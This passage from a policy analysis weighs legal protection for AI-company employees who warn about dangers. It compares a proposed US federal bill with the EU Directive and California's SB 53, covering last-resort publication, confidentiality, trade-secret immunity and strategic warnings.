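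US government employees have more freedom to take their warnings to the press. The court protected Chambers's warning even though she gave it to a newspaper. A bill that borrows the test from her case would not protect an AI engineer who gave the same newspaper an equally specific warning.

#### Publishing confidential information as a last resort

Only the EU has enacted any part of the fourth principle, and only for breaches, whereas the signatories wanted it to cover any concern about risk. Gitau and colleagues propose extending the federal bill's protection to cases where reporting has failed or would be futile, or where the danger is imminent and serious. These conditions closely resemble the Directive's but would apply to dangers as well as breaches.

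### Should the law protect warnings about lawful conduct?

An employer could object that nobody can tell in advance which warnings would be protected. People in AI disagree sharply about the risks, and almost any release worries someone on the staff. If every worried employee could claim protection, a company that had obeyed every rule might face a lawsuit whenever it dismissed one.

The words "substantial and specific" exclude most such claims, since a general belief that AI is moving too fast does not identify a specific danger. Some cases would still be hard, particularly those about unlikely disasters. If a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping someone start a pandemic, courts would have to weigh the low probability against the enormous harm, and they could not learn how to do so from cases about traffic patrols. But the Directive also creates uncertainty, because an engineer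 has to guess whether a weak filter breaches Article 55, whereas under a danger test she would at least be judging something she understands.

Protecting employees who warn about lawful dangers still leaves legislators to choose which risks to prohibit, although it may seem undemocratic to help an employee reopen that choice. Her warning cannot stop a release, because the authority may take no action and the company remains free to go ahead. Legislators also need to hear about a lawful danger before they can decide whether it should remain lawful, and Senator Coons has complained that technology companies know much more about the risks of their products than regulators do (Senator Coons's office, 2025).

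The federal bill is most open to objection on confidentiality. Unlike the Directive, it does not limit employees to disclosing necessary information, and it would let them send a warning to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, whose offices may not be able to keep a sensitive test report secure. By contrast, SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public records law and requires the Attorney General to consider trade secrets and public safety before passing them on.

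The missing limit could also hurt employees. The bill protects only a "lawful act". A 2016 federal law gives people immunity for revealing trade secrets to officials in confidence when they report a suspected violation of law, but that immunity might not cover a warning about a danger that breaks no law. The company could then argue that the engineer disclosed its secrets unlawfully and so lost the bill's protection. Congress could prevent this by extending the immunity to warnings about substantial and specific dangers, provided they reveal only what the recipient needs to understand the danger.

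Employers may also fear that someone who expects to lose her job will file a warning to make herself harder to dismiss. Laws that protect reports of breaches carry the same risk, but a danger is easier to allege than a breach. If the company documented her poor work before the warning, it should be able to show that it would have dismissed her anyway. A company that had good reasons but didn't record them might lose, because clear and convincing evidence is a demanding standard. A real drawback of protecting employees who warn of dangers is that some employers would probably keep a few people they had good reason to dismiss.
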